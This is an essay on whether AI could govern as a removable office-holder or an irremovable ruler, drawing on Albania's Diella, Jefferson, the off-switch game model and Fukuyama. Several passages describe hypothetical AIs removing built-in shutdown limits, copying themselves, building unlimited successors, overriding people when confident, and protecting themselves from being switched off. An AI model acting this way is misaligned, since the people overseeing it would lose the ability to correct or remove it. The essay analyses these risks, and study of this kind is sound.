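Albania has already given an AI a ministerial title. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the state's online services portal, as the minister for public procurement. He said that decisions on government contracts would gradually pass to it, and that this would rid them of corruption. Diella's speech played on screens in parliament, where the opposition protested that the appointment was unconstitutional.

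Rama's government could overrule Diella or switch it off, so it was not a ruler. It was hardly a minister either, because Albanian members of parliament could not usefully censure it or threaten its career, and they could not send it to prison for taking a bribe. The presidential decree that appointed the cabinet dealt with this by making Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, so he answered for it much as he would for a faulty computer system.

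Responsibility also lay with the people who built Diella. In December 2025 prosecutors placed the head of the state agency that had developed it under house arrest, on suspicion of rigging tenders. An AI that takes no bribes can still make corrupt decisions if the people who write its rules or supply its data are dishonest. Those people may be harder to notice when the public sees a minister with a pleasant face who cannot be imprisoned. Albanians at least knew whom to question, but Rama's promise to answer for Diella would have been meaningless if it had been able to overrule him.

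### Agreeing once and for all

Nobody has voted on an artificial ruler, and Albanians did not vote on Diella. Obsolete accepts that people might sensibly hand particular decisions to machines, but sees "a world of difference" between that and a few technologists making a permanent choice for everyone. Anthropic has consulted around 1,000 Americans about Claude's constitution. Obsolete dismisses such consultations as market research, since the company decides what to do with the answers. A referendum would meet this objection, at least for those who voted.

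Voters have approved rulers they could not vote out. In November 1852 about 97% of French voters approved making Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte emperor, after he had seized power and silenced much of the opposition. Even a completely free vote would have given them no way to dismiss him. He lost his throne in 1870, after the Prussian army captured him at Sedan. Voters who are free to refuse a ruler can, by approving him, give up the power they would need to remove him later.

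John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. He reasoned that we let people make their own choices out of respect for their freedom, and this choice would end that freedom. A vote for an irremovable ruler is open to the same objection, and it would also take away the freedom of the minority who voted against it.

People sometimes have good reason to make a decision hard to reverse. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and governments make central banks independent so that ministers cannot print money before an election. But the crew untied Odysseus once they had passed the island, and a legislature can change a central bank's mandate. These arrangements protect people from a passing temptation, but they don't help if the original decision was a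 mistake.

People who were not yet born when a ruler was accepted had no say in the decision. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in September 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but has no right to bind the next. From French mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within about nineteen years. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years, and that enforcing one for longer was "an act of force, and not of right". People live longer now, so the same calculation would probably give something over thirty years.

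Madison disagreed, replying that a government so often up for renewal would never earn the respect that comes with age, and that some debts, such as those for lasting improvements, benefit the people who inherit them. He also thought that a generation that leaves an old law in place has tacitly accepted it, because otherwise nobody who came of age after a vote would have to obey the result.

Tacit acceptance counts as consent only if people could have refused. In 1748 David Hume compared subjects who cannot afford to leave their country with a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. Hume argued that the man does not consent to the captain's authority by staying on board, because he could leave only by leaping into the ocean. Americans who keep their constitution could amend it, though with difficulty. People born under an irremovable ruler would have no way to replace it, so their silence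 could not count as consent.

Agelessness makes Jefferson's problem worse. If voters choose a fifty-year-old human as president for life, the youngest of them will probably outlive him. Everyone who agreed to an artificial ruler would die while it was still in power, and it would then govern only people who had never been asked. The same is true of an ageless human, and of any old constitution that people cannot amend.

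### Five ways to remove a ruler

Consent would matter less if each generation could reverse it. Several arrangements would allow this, and they require very different things of people.

| Means of removal | Who has to act | What they have to know | What they still have to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Voters, and then whoever enforces the result | Whether someone else would govern better | The count and the armed forces |
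| Fixed term | The ruler, or whoever makes it leave | The date | The armed forces, and a successor who is ready |
| Lapse unless renewed | Nobody, unless people want the ruler to stay | Whether they want more of the same | Whether officials and machines stop obeying it |
| Human veto | The holders of the veto, every time | What a decision will do, before it takes effect | Whatever carries the decision out |
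| Built-in expiry | Nobody | Nothing | The ruler's design, and a country that can run without it |

Elections require the most knowledge from people, because voters must compare the ruler with an alternative. They also require that an alternative exist. If Alexander's elected AI governed well for twenty years, the human candidates might have no experience of governing, and the rival AIs might be near copies of the one in office. An election would then give voters little choice.

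A fixed term requires less judgement because nobody has to show that the ruler has failed. Rome gave its early dictators six months and a mandate to preserve the constitution, not to change it. Rost retells the story of Cincinnatus, who took the post in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks this worked because a dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered for refusing. Julius Caesar, who had a loyal army, became dictator for life in 44 BC, and his opponents removed him by stabbing him to death. An artificial ruler with an automated army would be in Caesar's position, except that its opponents could not kill it that way.

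Jefferson preferred laws that expire automatically over laws that stay in force until people repeal them. He wrote that repeal would be just as good if the majority could always get its way, but factions, bribery and unequal representation prevent this. Suppose that 40% of the electorate want to keep a ruler, 35% want to remove it and 25% do not vote. The ruler stays if removal requires the votes of half the electorate, but goes if renewal requires them. Rost examines a limited role for a superintelligence and makes periodic reauthorisation a condition of it.

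England has used this device to control its army. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament gave the Crown legal power to discipline soldiers for only about a year at a time, so a king who wanted to keep an army had to keep summoning Parliament. The British armed forces still need a new act at least every five years. The threat of letting the power lapse worked because human soldiers would know that their officers could no longer lawfully punish them for going home. If the soldiers are machines, somebody has to make sure that they stop obeying when the authority lapses, because the power to depose a ruler would no longer rest with human supporters, as it always has.

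A veto lets people stop a single bad decision without removing the ruler, but they must understand the decision in time to block it. Suppose an artificial ruler makes 10,000 significant decisions a day and a hundred reviewers can each study five. Together they can examine 500, or 5%, and if the ruler picks which ones, the veto is nearly useless.

The effect of even a formal right to object may depend on support from elsewhere. Rost describes the "yellow card", which lets national parliaments in the European Union make the Commission review a proposal, though the Commission may then keep it. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a draft law on the right to strike, and the Commission withdrew it. It said that governments did not support the law anyway and denied that the objections had changed its mind.

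### A ruler designed to die

Built-in expiry is the only arrangement that doesn't require anyone to act or know anything. Gibson considers building an irreversible shutdown into an artificial mind, set for a particular date, a particular number of operations or an arbitrary moment. A ruler built this way would be certain to die, as Musk thought only human dictators were.

Gibson doubts that the time limit would be reliable. The AI might remove it, copy itself as the end approached, or design successors without one. Designing successors seems especially hard to rule out, because a ruler would normally oversee the building of new systems. Most human dictatorships survive the dictator's natural death, and an artificial ruler would know the date of its own and have decades to prepare.

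His other objection is moral. He assumes that the artificial mind matters as much as a human being, and compares limiting its life with altering an embryo so that the child will live for 40 years instead of 80. He thinks limiting the AI's life is worse, because the child would have died eventually, whereas the AI might never have died. Doing this for human safety would treat the AI as a mere means. Gibson concludes that prudence favours built-in death but is not enough to justify it.

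This objection is much weaker if the AI loses its power but not its life. Nobody has a right to govern forever, and a ruler can leave office alive, as former presidents do. An AI of great moral importance could do other work after leaving office, such as proving theorems. But a living ex-ruler can return to power. Napoleon left exile on Elba after less than a year and was ruling France again within weeks. People who feared a similar return would have to choose between their own safety and what they owed the AI. Gibson's argument gives them a reason to hesitate only if the AI has moral status.

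Built-in death would also end the lives of good rulers, including, as Gibson notes, a morally perfect AI. And it might come too late, since someone who was forty when the ruler turned cruel could die before a fifty-year limit took effect.

### Whether the ruler would have reason to give way

All of these arrangements work more easily if the ruler accepts them. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used a mathematical model of an idealised AI to study when an AI would have reason to let a human switch it off. The AI in the model wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow or stop it.

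Suppose the plan is to flood a valley for a reservoir. The AI thinks there is a 60% chance the reservoir is worth +10 to the people affected and a 40% chance it is worth −10. Doing nothing is worth 0.

- If the AI acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it defers to people who never make mistakes, they allow the reservoir when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

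The AI does better by deferring because the people have information it lacks. If they press the switch, the AI can infer that the reservoir was a bad idea, and if it shares their goals, being stopped serves its goals too.

If people block a good plan, or allow a bad one, a fraction e of the time, deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, which simplifies to 6 − 10e. When they err 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5. When they err 40% of the time, it is worth 2, the same as acting at once. Above 40%, the AI does better by ignoring them.

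The 40% is also the AI's own chance of being wrong, and this is no coincidence. When the gains and losses are equal in size, as they are here, an AI that expects to do good by acting should defer only to people who err less often than it does. With people who err 10% of the time, the values are:

| AI's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
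| 60% | 2 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 |

A ruler that was 99% sure of its plans would therefore override people for their own good, even if they were right nine times out of ten. If its confidence was justified, they would usually be better off. If it was right only 60% of the time, it would still act at once, and its average payoff would be 2 instead of the 5 it could have had by letting people check its plans. An AI that is wrongly sure of itself most needs a check, but in this model it has no reason to accept one.

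The model assumes that the AI wants what its subjects want, which is a generous assumption. A ruler with other aims would gain nothing from learning that its subjects disliked the reservoir. The model also includes only one human, or a group that agrees, whereas the farmers in the valley and the thirsty city downstream would press different buttons.

A confident ruler would have a reason to defer if it valued people's control over their own affairs for its own sake. If it counted each decision they made as worth an extra 2, deferring would be worth 10.9 to the ruler that was 99% sure, so it would wait. Rost mentions that a very capable AI might also work out for itself that accepting correction preserves the trust it needs to govern. But in both cases the people would have a veto only because the ruler thought they should. That attitude is a good quality in an office-holder, but people who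 could not remove their ruler would still depend on its goodwill, as a slave depends on a master's kindness.

### Judging a ruler much cleverer than its subjects

People can't use any power of removal well unless they can tell how their ruler is doing. They have been able to so far because, as Rost points out, rulers and ruled have had similar minds. He gives the example of central banks, which are powerful, expert and unelected. Legislators, with help from their own economists, can check whether inflation met its target. They can question the bank's governor, understand the answers and appoint someone else. The governor of a secretive bank may still have to testify, and one who testifies badly may still lose the job, so the other checks can still work when one fails.

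With a superintelligence, each of these checks would depend on whether its overseers could understand what it was doing. They might see that unemployment had risen but not be able to tell whether the AI had caused it. Its testimony would be useful only if they could assess it. And they could hardly appoint a better replacement without knowing what had gone wrong.

Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw it. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether offenders will commit further crimes. Its maker kept its workings a trade secret, but a statistician could have understood them. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult the program as long as it did not decide the sentence. This arrangement is workable because a judge can assess the same offender and reach a different conclusion.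 A judge who could not follow the reasoning would have to accept or reject the program's answer blindly.

Secrecy is usually the only thing that keeps people from understanding what a human dictatorship does. When the East German secret police's files opened to the public in 1992, ordinary people could read and understand what informers had written about them. An artificial ruler could open all its files on the first day, and its subjects might still be unable to understand them.

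People often judge experts by results. A patient who doesn't understand surgery can still tell whether he can walk again. Rost thinks that judging by results is the most promising way to justify an AI's authority, and suggests limiting its powers to areas where people can judge the outcome. But it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. If incomes grow by 2% a year under an artificial ruler, nobody may be able to say whether they would have grown by 3% under somebody else, and the artificial ruler may be the one compiling the figures.

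Rost's argument is strongest for slow and complicated decisions, and weaker for famine or torture, which people would recognise without help. He calls the failure of accountability "contingent", meaning that better tools for understanding AI might repair it, but adds that the label may understate the problem. Other AIs could audit the ruler, and he suggests several systems that check one another. People would then have to judge whether the auditors were honest, which may be easier than judging the ruler, particularly if the auditors disagree in public.

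### Forgetting how to govern

An AI that people can remove is an office-holder, not a dictator, however clever it is. This is the best reply to the claim that giving AI a large part in government must end in tyranny. But the reply depends on the power to remove it, which people have today and could lose without ever voting to give it up.

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist who has written about bureaucracies for decades, argues that every organisation has to delegate because subordinates know things their superiors do not and can react faster. Superiors keep control by setting rules in advance, reviewing results afterwards, and choosing and dismissing subordinates. The surest method is to appoint people whose judgement and loyalty they trust. Fukuyama thinks that people can still set rules for AI agents and review what they do, but will have much less control over how those agents make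 decisions.

Fukuyama expects people to delegate too much, as most organisations do. In 1995 Barings, one of Britain's oldest banks, collapsed because it had given a young trader, Nick Leeson, too much freedom. Other banks tightened their controls and carried on. Fukuyama is not sure that people could recover in the same way from trusting an AI too far. He imagines a conflict in which China finds a way to shut down America's most powerful AIs, and asks whether Americans would really forbid those systems from protecting themselves. Those protections might also stop Americans from shutting the systems down, or people might lose the password needed to do so.

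An AI could become the ruler without a war or any single vote to make it one. Rost points out that a legislature that sees an AI manage floods well may ask it to manage the water supply, then farming, then trade. Each step would be lawful and probably sensible. In an emergency, the AI might act beyond its powers, succeed, and receive permission afterwards.

Meanwhile, people would get out of practice at governing. A minister who reviews an AI's three proposals for a new pension system does not learn how to design one. She can judge the proposals only because she, or someone who taught her, once did such work without help. Her successors might sound as competent while understanding less each year. As long as the AI performed well, nothing would reveal the loss. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 62% of Americans saw a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own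 decisions without AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Some evidence suggests that skills can fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had started using AI to help them spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% a few months after. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop, but the doctors were experienced and had done the task thousands of times.

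Governing would be harder to relearn than colonoscopy because it depends on thousands of people who know how to work together. A human dictator may wreck courts and parties, but he still needs people to run the railways and collect taxes, and they still know how after he falls. An automated state would eventually have no such people. An official who was 45 when the machines took over would be 75 thirty years later, and after sixty years hardly anyone alive would have drawn up a national budget. Even if an ageless ruler were willing to leave, its subjects might beg it to stay because the hospitals would close without it.

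Whether an AI is an office-holder or a dictator can therefore change even if the AI itself does not. A country has a real power to remove its AI if it could replace it within a month with only some confusion, but that power exists only in law if replacing the AI would starve half the population. Most cases would fall somewhere between these, and people would probably disagree about whether their own country could really remove its AI.

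People could find out whether they can still govern without an artificial ruler by practising. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars once it had satellites, then brought the training back in the 2010s in case an enemy jammed the signals. A country with an AI in high office could run itself without the AI for a month every year, with human ministers making real decisions and living with the results. Those months would be worse governed than the rest, and some people might die because of the mistakes. The better the AI was at its job, the more harm each exercise would do and the stronger the case for cancelling the exercises would look, especially to voters who had never known the AI to fail.
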